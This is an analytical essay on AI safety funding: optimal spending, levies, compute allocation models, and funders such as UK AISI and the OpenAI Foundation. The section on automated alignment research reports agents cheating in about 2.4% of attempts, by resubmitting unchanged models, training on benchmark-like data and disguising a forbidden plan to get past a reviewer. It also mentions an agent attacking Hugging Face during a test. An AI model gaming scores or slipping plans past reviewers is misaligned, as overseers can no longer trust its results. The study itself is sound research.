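Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending by only 30%. Once the risk is high enough to justify a safety program, each doubling adds $0.7 billion, the cost of halving the expected loss again. But spending grows faster than risk at the top of the table, where the risk is lowest and a small increase can make a safety program worthwhile for the first time.

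A developer might spend too little on safety because it would bear only part of the loss its product could cause. In the same example, if it would bear only a tenth of the $1 trillion loss, its expected loss at a 1% risk is $1 billion and its best choice is to spend nothing, while the best amount for society is $2.3 billion. A regulator could correct this by charging the developer for the expected harm that remained after its safety work. The developer would then choose to spend $2.3 billion without anyone setting its safety budget.

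Safety spending should rise in strict proportion to the risk if the risk becomes harder to reduce at the same rate as it grows. If *p* rises from 1% to 2% and *k* also doubles to $2 billion, the best spending doubles to $4.6 billion. This is somewhat plausible, since more capable systems are harder to oversee. The same reasoning could even justify spending a fixed share of R&D budgets on safety if the expected loss and *k* both grew in line with those budgets, but nobody has shown that they do.

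There is a limit to what spending can achieve. If *k* rose to $10 billion, the best safety spending would be zero, even though the risk was still 1%. The sensible response would then be to delay or cancel the release.

### What the charge could be based on

A regulator cannot charge for risk directly, so it would need to charge for something it can count. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a corrective tax should track the harm an activity imposes on others, and a uniform tax on a proxy may misprice that harm. A broad definition of AI would extend the tax to harmless activities, while a narrow one would make the tax easy to avoid. Large AI companies also have the resources to weaken a tax or shift its cost to smaller firms.

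The one-third proposal is based on a company's R&D budget, which companies already track and which tends to grow as they build more capable models. But a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would owe less, and a company with many products would have to decide which of its research counted as AI. Fox proposes using countries' R&D spending instead. He estimates that 11 countries could increase global alignment spending almost tenfold by contributing 1% of their annual R&D spending to a common fund. That would spread the cost widely, but it would not charge the companies that create the risk.

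Revenue is easier to audit than risk and gives some idea of how widely people use a product. A 1% charge on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised $163 million. However, a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during a test, when a charge on revenue would have raised nothing from it. Such a charge would also take more from a popular but harmless product than from a dangerous one with few customers.

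Training compute is closer to the source of the risk, and Gan notes that outsiders can detect and measure it. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would also affect people who use GPUs for weather forecasts or medical research, and a national tax would give developers a reason to train their models abroad. Training compute will also become a worse guide to danger if developers learn to reach the same capabilities with fewer chips.

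Capability thresholds track danger most directly. Bengio and colleagues want safety standards to depend on what a model can do, for example whether it can copy itself without human help, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. They also ask companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model reaches a threshold. But tests can miss capabilities, and developers have discovered some only after releasing a model. A developer that had to pay more after a worrying result would have a reason to test less thoroughly, so someone else would need to run the tests.

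Combining these measures would probably work best. A regulator could use training compute to decide which developers to include, since it can estimate compute before a model is finished. It could then use capability tests to set the rate, and apply that rate to R&D spending. With illustrative rates, a developer might normally have to put 5% of its R&D budget toward safety research, and 15% once an independent test showed that its model could break into well-defended networks. Required spending would then rise with the danger, without anyone having to calculate the exact probability of a catastrophe.

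### If nobody can measure the risk

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer measures the probability of a car crash, because there is no record of past cases. Surveys of researchers collect opinions, which are better evidence of whether safety spending should rise than of how much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites one in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, but a government can't work out from that how much to spend.

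That paper suggests mandatory insurance against catastrophic risks. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster would have a strong reason to estimate how likely the disaster is and to demand precautions. But insurers would start with as little data as everyone else, and because a $1 trillion claim could bankrupt them, they would have less reason to price the largest risks properly.

A regulator can set a reasonable budget without knowing the risk precisely. In the worked case, a tenfold increase in the risk, from 1% to 10%, only doubles the best spending, from $2.3 billion to $4.6 billion. A regulator who misjudged the risk by that much would still choose a budget within a factor of two of the best one.

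Overestimating the risk also costs society less than underestimating it. If the regulator plans for a 10% risk when the true risk is 1%, it spends $4.6 billion instead of $2.3 billion, which leaves society about $1.4 billion worse off than the best choice, after counting the extra harm prevented. If it plans for 1% when the true risk is 10%, society is about $6.7 billion worse off, because far more of the expected harm remains. This is a reasonable argument for leaning towards higher spending, unless the true risk is so small that no spending is worthwhile.

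A mistake about effectiveness can be more serious. If *k* is $10 billion rather than $1 billion, spending $2.3 billion on a 1% risk removes only about a fifth of it, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. Estimates of effectiveness are uncertain by much more than a factor of ten. Jones's baseline is equivalent to a *k* of about $45 trillion, although he is considering a far larger loss. Better evidence about what safety research achieves would therefore help more in setting the right level of spending than another survey about the probability of disaster.

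## What would more safety spending buy, and what would it displace?

Spending extra safety money only on hiring would add little research at first, because few people are trained to do the work. Some of the money can now buy compute instead. In an August 2026 study, AI agents costing about $4 an hour found better fixes for seven known alignment failures than experienced researchers had proposed, although all seven already had benchmarks (standard tests with a score). A frontier developer has to take the compute for such work from customers or from capability research. In one economic model, taking it from customers costs less under the main assumptions, but the reverse is true under others that may fit Anthropic better.

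### Can the field absorb the money?

Research can only grow as fast as the supply of people who can do it. According to the newsletter The Counterfactual, a few thousand people work on AI risk, and the field could not absorb billions of dollars in research funding. Jones's suggested minimum of $310 billion a year would pay for 310,000 researchers at $1 million each, about a hundred times as many people as the field has.

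If funders spend faster than the field grows, much of the money will raise the pay of people who already do the work. New entrants need years of training, and the experienced researchers who supervise them have less time for their own projects. Funders would also have to accept proposals they would previously have turned down.

Someone also has to judge those proposals, and The Counterfactual counts roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers in all of AI safety. At Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, the technical safety team gave out $140 million in a year with three investigators, or nearly $47 million per investigator.

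This shortage may be easier to fix than it looks. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote that his team had tripled in size and roughly tripled its grants, with about the same impact per dollar. If he is right, good projects were going unfunded because nobody had time to assess them. But he was judging his own team's work, and tripling a small budget does not show that the field could absorb a hundredfold increase.

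Money can also attract people who are already trained. The Counterfactual proposes hiring senior researchers away from capability work, where most earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. Hiring a thousand of them would cost up to $1 billion a year, and each hire would remove one person from capability research. The newsletter also proposes training more grantmakers, building compute clusters for safety work, and recruiting the operations managers and fundraisers that research groups lack.

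The Counterfactual points out that developers can ignore technical advances unless the law requires their use, and it would spend billions on media campaigns and lobbying before research. This is a fair criticism of grants to outside researchers, but it applies less to spending within developers, whose safety staff can change the models themselves.

Some research also takes time however many people work on it. In *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, a December 2024 forum post, campaigners for more alignment funding guessed that doubling the time available would double progress, but doubling the number of trained people would less than double it. They thought funding would have to rise eightfold, to $1.6 billion a year, to match the benefit of doubling the time before superhuman AI arrives.

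The campaigners' numbers fit a rule in which progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Doubling the time would let the field train twice as many people, which would produce 2 × √2, or about 2.8, times as much progress. With no extra time, the same progress would take eight times as many people, since √8 is also about 2.8. The campaigners called this a very rough estimate and gave no data for it, but the direction is plausible.

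### What compute can do

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take over some alignment research. The agents tried to correct ten failures in small open models by training the models further. Two of the three authors were at Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model.

| Failure | What the model does |
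|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
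| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and ignores what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, and then five others worked on fixes in parallel. Each of the five read the survey and the others' results, chose a method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. A monitoring program checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, and a separate program scored the result. This cycle repeated for up to 48 hours. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data and from copying the answers of a stronger model.

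The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the new training closed. For example, training that raises the share of honest answers from 40% to 70% scores (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method got zero unless it improved every one. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

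On all ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also held up in most of the simulated conversations Chen and colleagues used as a further check.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

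The contest favored the agents. The researchers had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck inflated its score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to win. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers at frontier developers might have done better.

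The agents were still much cheaper per hour, at about $4 each compared with $150 for each researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, while one researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200. The $960 excludes both the roughly 75 hours of chip time for training 150 models and the work of the people who chose and checked the benchmarks.

At that price, a shortage of researchers is a weak reason not to fund work on known, measurable failures. But this work can't use a large budget, since running the agents on all ten failures would cost less than $10,000. Larger sums would make more sense for frontier models, which cost far more to train, and for failures that only appear after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues expect such failures to need many long experiments.

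The researchers also tested a task closer to a developer's real work, in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The training used only about 2,400 examples. However, the agent tuned its data to that same audit, which covered only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Outside researchers could not have run this test because they had no access to the unreleased model.

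The agents relied heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one approach, which built on a technique published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap, down from 29.4%, though each figure comes from a single run. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. This may mean that current agents need no guidance from experienced researchers beyond the human literature, which agents with and without a human idea both read.

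Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Others trained on data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspected cases.

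The main limit is that these agents need a score to improve. They cannot fix a failure that nobody has noticed, and a benchmark may not reflect how a model behaves in real use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. They cite a 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, who warn that automated research can be dangerous where people cannot reliably judge it, because errors pass unnoticed. Funders would still have to pay people to discover new failures, build tests for them and decide which results to trust.

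### What Anthropic tells investors

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic acknowledged in its draft share prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic called its safety programs "resource-intensive" and their financial returns uncertain.

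Preventing harm to outsiders may earn a developer nothing, so uncertain financial returns do not mean that safety research is ineffective. Investors might still reasonably ask why the company should pay for such research.

Cash does not appear to be the tightest constraint. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is more than 300 times the rough estimate of its safety compute costs for the preceding six months. But Anthropic contracts for most of its compute years ahead and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. Gan quotes the filing as saying that the company manages its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Extra cash therefore cannot quickly ease the competition for chips.

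Competition makes capability research hard to cut. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying competitive requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a warning that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can automate the development of its own models.

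Anthropic also disputes that safety and capability are simple rivals. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, it argues that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. If so, some capability research is also an investment in safety, but a company that sells powerful models has a commercial interest in saying so. Any tally of safety spending would also need a rule for counting work that serves both purposes.

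Anthropic could face lawsuits for misleading investors, so its prospectus is good evidence that this competition exists. We can infer little from it about how severe the competition is, because companies list many risks as a precaution. Thezvi thinks Anthropic is understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look more like a normal company.

### Gan's model of who gives way

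In the November 2026 preprint *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Gan models one developer from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer's compute doubles every six months. In Gan's example, the developer starts by allocating 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

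The pace of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute that capability research receives. If the developer halves the share of its compute that goes to this research, progress at any given date and capability level slows to 71% of its former pace. The final milestone slips by only about four months, from month 18 to month 22, because the developer keeps adding compute.

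Safety research builds up knowledge, and the rate of learning depends on *s*, the share of compute it receives:

learning rate = ½ + ½ · √(*s*/5%)

At the starting safety share of 5%, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and might come, for instance, from watching how released models behave. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

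Gan measures danger as a hazard, the probability per month of permanently losing control of AI if this has not already happened:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) · exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is the risk from spending a month at the current capability level, *k* is the risk from each step to a higher level, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. If *H* is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*).

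If the extra compute for safety research comes from serving customers, every capability arrives on schedule but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, later milestones slip. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each dangerous capability arrives, but society also spends longer exposed to each level of risk. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when capability research is complete.

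Gan's hypothetical regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service, and lets no capability arrive more than 12 months late. Within these limits, the safety share can rise from 5% to 14.8% if the increase comes entirely from the customers' share at a constant rate, which reduces that share from 45% to 35.2%.

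From that point, Gan compares the two ways to add a little more safety compute, which are taking it from capability research and taking it from customers. The first removes 25% more hazard, but how much customers lose under the second depends on whether they can use the compute that becomes free at the end.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Cost to customers, in units of Gan's service index | Hazard removed per unit of cost |
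|---|---:|---:|
| Customers | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed compute | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 37.1 | 0.111 |

The dividing line is where customers end up with 63.5% of all compute. Gan assumes that the value of services grows with the square root of the compute behind them. If customers have 35.2% before completion and a share *c* afterwards, completion raises the value of their services by √(*c*/0.352) − 1. Taking compute from capability research hurts customers less than taking it from their services if that increase is below 34%, meaning *c* is below 0.352 × 1.34² ≈ 0.635. Above that share, customers gain enough from an early finish that they do better to give up some service now.

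After completion, customers would have 95% of compute if they could use everything that capability research no longer needed, and 45% if they could use none of it. Gan takes 95% as the main case, so more safety spending would take compute from customers.

### How far the modelled risk falls

In Gan's main scenario, the full-speed plan has a 75% probability of catastrophe. Raising safety research to a constant 14.8% of compute, with the increase taken from customer service, lowers that to 57.7%. Making the same total cut to customer service, but concentrating it early, lowers it to 51%. Under this early plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% halfway through capability development. Early safety work reduces every later hazard, and it takes less from customers because the models are weaker then and the developer has less compute. If the full-speed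 risk is 25%, the early plan lowers it to 14%.

These risks are assumptions. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and added 25% as a lower-risk case. Gan also assumed how effective safety research is, setting it so that pausing capability research for 12 months at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%.

Total hazard falls by a little under half in both cases. The model cannot show that more safety compute would halve the danger, because that result follows largely from the effectiveness Gan assumed. It is more useful for comparing ways of paying.

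Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top experts, perhaps because an AI that people still control can help align its successors. In one test that drops this assumption, the choice between customers and capability research barely changes, but a constant 11.5% plan leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

### What would reverse the answer

A higher threshold favors taking compute from capability research. If it exceeds 100%, capability research is the cheaper source whatever customers can use.

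| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---:|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Extra compute loses its value to customers faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% |
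| Extra compute loses its value to customers more slowly (power of three-quarters) | 42.9% |

The share of compute that capability research already takes may matter most in practice. In Gan's model, once that share exceeds 64%, extra safety compute should come from capability research, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026 was 73%, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. That is reasonable but uncertain, because not all of the 73% was research. The 2025 figure was at least 62%, a lower bound just short of the threshold.

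The productivity of safety research matters because delay gives researchers more time but also prolongs exposure to risky models. If the research achieves little, the added exposure outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and customers become the better source of funding.

The model also covers the objection about trained people. If progress depends mostly on people and time, then most safety learning needs no dedicated compute. More chips would add little, while slowing capability research would give everyone more time to work. If agents can do much of the research, as Chen and colleagues found for measurable failures, extra compute is worth more and there is a stronger case for taking it from customers. A developer could tell which case applies by checking whether its safety projects are waiting for chips or for people.

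Gan leaves out several things that would matter to a real regulator. The model has a single developer with no profit motive, and a 12-month limit on delay takes the place of rivals. In the model, the regulator can also see exactly how the developer uses its compute.

### A cap on capability research

Larsen and Dean, who work with the AI Futures Project, want developers to move compute away from capability research, mainly to slow that research. Their November 2026 proposal would cap capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 and move the rest to customers, safety research and other uses. An independent auditor would check the company's figures. In their illustration of the shift, an invented company keeps 19% of its compute for capability research, slightly above the proposed cap.

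| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers gain the most compute here, whereas they lose compute in Gan's main case. Of the 45 percentage points that capability research gives up, 32 go to customers and only 7 to other research. That may suit safety research, which has few trained people, because safety teams would not have to find a use for all the freed compute. The developer would also lose less, because it could sell more use of its existing models. But this assumes that customers would buy more than twice as much compute from a company whose models were improving more slowly. Anthropic's unmet demand makes that plausible for now.

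Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. Gan's formula gives a similar delay of about nine months to the final milestone if capability research is cut from 64% to 15% throughout an 18-month period. This result only weakly supports their estimate, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project too.

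The cap could also limit some safety research. Larsen and Dean count compute as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the work also improves safety. This stops a company from relabelling its training runs as safety work. But an experiment that made a model both more honest and more useful would have to compete with new training runs for the same 15%.

The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on what people do with the extra time. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up longer-lasting controls. They say they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and that they are not very confident in any given detail.

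## Who should pay, and through what kind of fund?

AI developers should probably pay for most safety research, because they create the risk and have most of the money, but they should not choose all of the projects. A compulsory levy paid into an independent fund would suit research that competitors and the public can use. Research on unreleased models needs the developers' cooperation, whoever pays for it. Funding from outside the companies currently relies on government grants and voluntary giving, and payments so far fall well short of the largest pledges.

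| Model | Who pays | Base | Who chooses the projects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required share of a company's own budget | Each developer | Its R&D money or compute | The developer | The company relabels ordinary work or treats the minimum as a maximum |
| Levy into an independent fund | All developers above some size | Revenue, R&D spending or compute | The fund's board and reviewers | Politicians hold back the money, or the payers gain influence |
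| Pool run by industry | Members | Dues or pledges | Members, or people they appoint | Contributions stay small |
| Government grants | Taxpayers | The public budget | Officials and expert reviewers | A promised round does not happen |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The donors' wealth | Donors and their staff | Giving rises and falls with the value of AI shares |

### A required share of a company's own budget

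A law could require each developer to spend a minimum share of its R&D money or compute on safety research, while letting the company choose the projects. This needs no new grant-making body, and a company's own researchers already have access to its models. It could also direct more money to safety research than the other options. On the rough assumptions used earlier, a one-third share would have cost Anthropic about $2.2 billion in compute in the first half of 2026, around 60 times the first funding round of the UK's Alignment Project.

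Since 2014, India has required larger companies to spend 2% of their average net profit from the previous three years on social projects, which they choose from a list of permitted causes. They spend roughly 300 billion rupees a year, or between $3 billion and $4 billion. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) found that companies previously spending less than 2% increased their spending, but those spending more reduced it.

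The same could happen with safety research. Anthropic reported using 6% of its R&D compute for safety research during one week in July. If a law set the minimum at 5%, Anthropic could cut its safety compute by a sixth and still comply. A higher minimum would prevent this at Anthropic, but it would give every company more reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research.

A required share also does little about the public-good problem, since a company can keep its results to itself. Brazil partly addresses this in its oil industry. Its older concession contracts require the operators of very productive fields to spend 1% of those fields' gross revenue on research, with at least half going to outside institutions. An AI law could similarly reserve part of the required share for universities, or count research only if the company publishes it.

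### A levy paid into an independent fund

Under a levy, developers pay for the research but don't choose which projects get funded. A company cannot steer the grants towards its own products, and a competitor that does no safety research still has to contribute. One risk is that the government collects the money and then fails to spend it, as happened with the US Nuclear Waste Fund. Another is that an agency will come to depend on the companies it regulates, a worry raised by the fees that drug companies pay to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

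Congress created the Nuclear Waste Fund in 1982 to pay for permanent storage of spent reactor fuel. Utilities paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. The fee raised around $750 million a year and, in its last years, was about 1% of the average retail price of power. In return, the Department of Energy agreed to start collecting the fuel by January 1998, but it still has not done so.

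The department could spend only what Congress approved each year. Under federal budget rules, the fees made the deficit look smaller, while any spending from the fund competed with other programs, so Congress had a reason to leave the money unspent. Nevada also fought the site Congress had chosen there, Yucca Mountain, and the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010.

The government stopped collecting the fee because utilities and state regulators sued. They argued that it could not keep charging for a program it had dropped, and in November 2013 a federal appeals court agreed. The department had estimated that the fund could end up with anything from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus, a range the judges considered useless for setting a fee. The department cut the fee to zero in May 2014. More than $40 billion remains in the fund, and taxpayers have separately paid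 utilities more than $10 billion in damages because the government did not collect their fuel.

An AI safety fund would need the legal right to spend its income without yearly approval. It would be harder to block than a nuclear waste repository, because it could support many projects in many places. But the levy that funds it could face a lawsuit over its rate, like the one over the nuclear waste fee, since nobody can calculate how much safety research is enough. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act required an official to check each year that the fee matched the expected cost. A law that fixed the rate of an AI levy, as tax laws do, would avoid that problem.

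Drug companies have paid for the review of their products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In fiscal year 2025, a company paid more than $4.3 million to submit one new drug application with clinical data. Fees under the act raise over $1 billion a year, and user fees of all kinds cover about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines. The agency used the money to hire reviewers. According to a 2002 report by the US government's audit office, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

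Critics say the fees have bought companies influence over the FDA as well as faster reviews. PDUFA expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, many of them deadlines. For the first ten years, the agency could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Defenders of the fees say that a company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug.

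This is mixed evidence of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but the negotiation every five years is still an avoidable weakness. A safety fund that had to agree its goals with developers before each renewal would have a reason to favor research they liked. Developers could advise the fund on what is technically feasible without having a vote on its grants or its future.

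In 2024, a group of scientists that included Bengio and Hinton called for global AI safety and verification funds to sponsor independent research, with money from governments, philanthropists and companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI could soon be beyond our control*). A fund with several kinds of payer would depend less on any one of them. Companies' contributions would be reliable only if governments made them compulsory.

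### A pool run by the industry

Developers could also pay into a shared fund and run it themselves. They can set one up in weeks, without waiting for a law, and they know the technology well. In other industries, companies have often done this after an accident that damaged all of them.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 led US utilities to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Members' dues, which were about $100 million a year around 2010, pay mainly for inspections and training. INPO's inspectors visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. Utilities take the grades seriously, partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The industry's shared insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

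A government regulator backs INPO, which may be why its advice works. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner replaced its top managers only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. A similar body for AI would be weaker unless a public agency could stop an unsafe model from running. INPO's confidentiality helps plant staff speak openly, but it means the public can't check the grades INPO gives plants.

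The Core Infrastructure Initiative is closer to a research fund. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted traffic for much of the web. The flaw let anyone read passwords and keys from a vulnerable server's memory. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies depended on it.

Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation had persuaded 13 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to pledge $100,000 a year each for three years, or $3.9 million in total. The money paid for full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit. This was a good result for a small sum, but it did not fix the wider problem, because voluntary pools tend to fund whatever has just failed. In December 2021, a severe flaw appeared in Log4j, another free component that companies everywhere used and a few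 volunteers maintained.

AI developers have their own shared fund. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million in initial commitments from those companies and several philanthropists. Outside researchers could apply for grants, and the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first. OpenAI's nonprofit paid $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the institute, which has since disbanded, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That payment was almost certainly the OpenAI nonprofit's contribution to the Forum's fund.

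The initial commitments are very small for this industry. Anthropic alone earned about $10 million every three hours in the first half of 2026. The public-good problem also gives each member a reason to keep its payment low. A pool like this is better suited to jobs all its members want done, such as agreeing on common tests or sharing reports of dangerous behavior.

### Government grants

It makes sense for taxpayers to fund basic research that no company can profit from. The main current example is UK AISI's Alignment Project, which also has money from other sources. In February 2026 the British government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

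UK AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, so the £27 million (about $36 million) is the size of the fund rather than the amount paid so far. Individual grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI, and some come with compute or expert support. The topics include cryptography, game theory and cognitive science.

Several developers contribute alongside the government. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the backers, along with several philanthropic funds and public bodies from Canada and Australia. OpenAI's $7.5 million is the largest company contribution with a published amount.

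OpenAI says its grant does not influence which projects win. The arrangement supports this, since the money went to proposals that reviewers had already vetted, so it could increase the number of winners but had little chance to change the ranking. The company could have more influence in later rounds if officials want it to give again. The fund's expert advisory board also includes Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. There is no sign that this affected any grant, but a fund that wants to look independent should publish how it handles such conflicts.

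Continuity of funding is a bigger problem. The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but UK AISI told applicants that one was unlikely in 2026. Governments can fix this by approving several years of money at once, which is easier than fixing most problems in AI safety.

### Philanthropy and AI company shares

Philanthropic donors can move faster than governments and take larger risks on a single group. Coefficient Giving recently gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organization that combines automated research with theory, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's whole first round, though Resolution had fewer than 30 staff. Its founders argue that this kind of research needs a large organization with a lot of compute.

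The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is far richer than any other funder in this field. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The amount it has promised differs greatly from the amount it has paid out.

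| Period | Grants and commitments | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 2024 | All grants | $7.6 million | Paid |
| 2025 | All grants | About $41 million | Granted |
| October 2025 | Curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | Promised, with no deadline |
| March 2026 | All programs, over the next year | At least $1 billion | Promised |
| June 2026 | AI resilience grants | Over $130 million | Close to final |
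| Eight months to early December 2026 | All programs | $1 billion | Approved, with several hundred million dollars paid |

The 2024 figure and the missing deadline come from WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The latest figures, from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on a New York Times article, show that the Foundation has increased its giving very quickly. The $1 billion it has approved covers at most 4% of the $25 billion commitment, since some of it went to programs outside that commitment.

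Little of the money paid by the end of 2025 went to safety research. The 2024 grants included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning very capable AI, and the $1 million for the fund at the Meridian Institute. Together these made up about a quarter of that year's giving. In December 2025 the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That was nearly all of the roughly $41 million it gave in 2025, so very little can have gone to safety research that year.

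The OpenAI Foundation has continued its community program, adding $9.5 million to the first round and giving a further $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026 (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). These grants help local groups explore AI and may do some good, but they don't make models safer.

Safety research is also only part of the new promises. Taylor writes in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the $1 billion covers medical research, jobs and community programs as well as AI resilience. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, lists four parts of AI resilience: biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. An equal split of the $130 million would give model safety about $33 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project's first round, though the actual split may be quite different.

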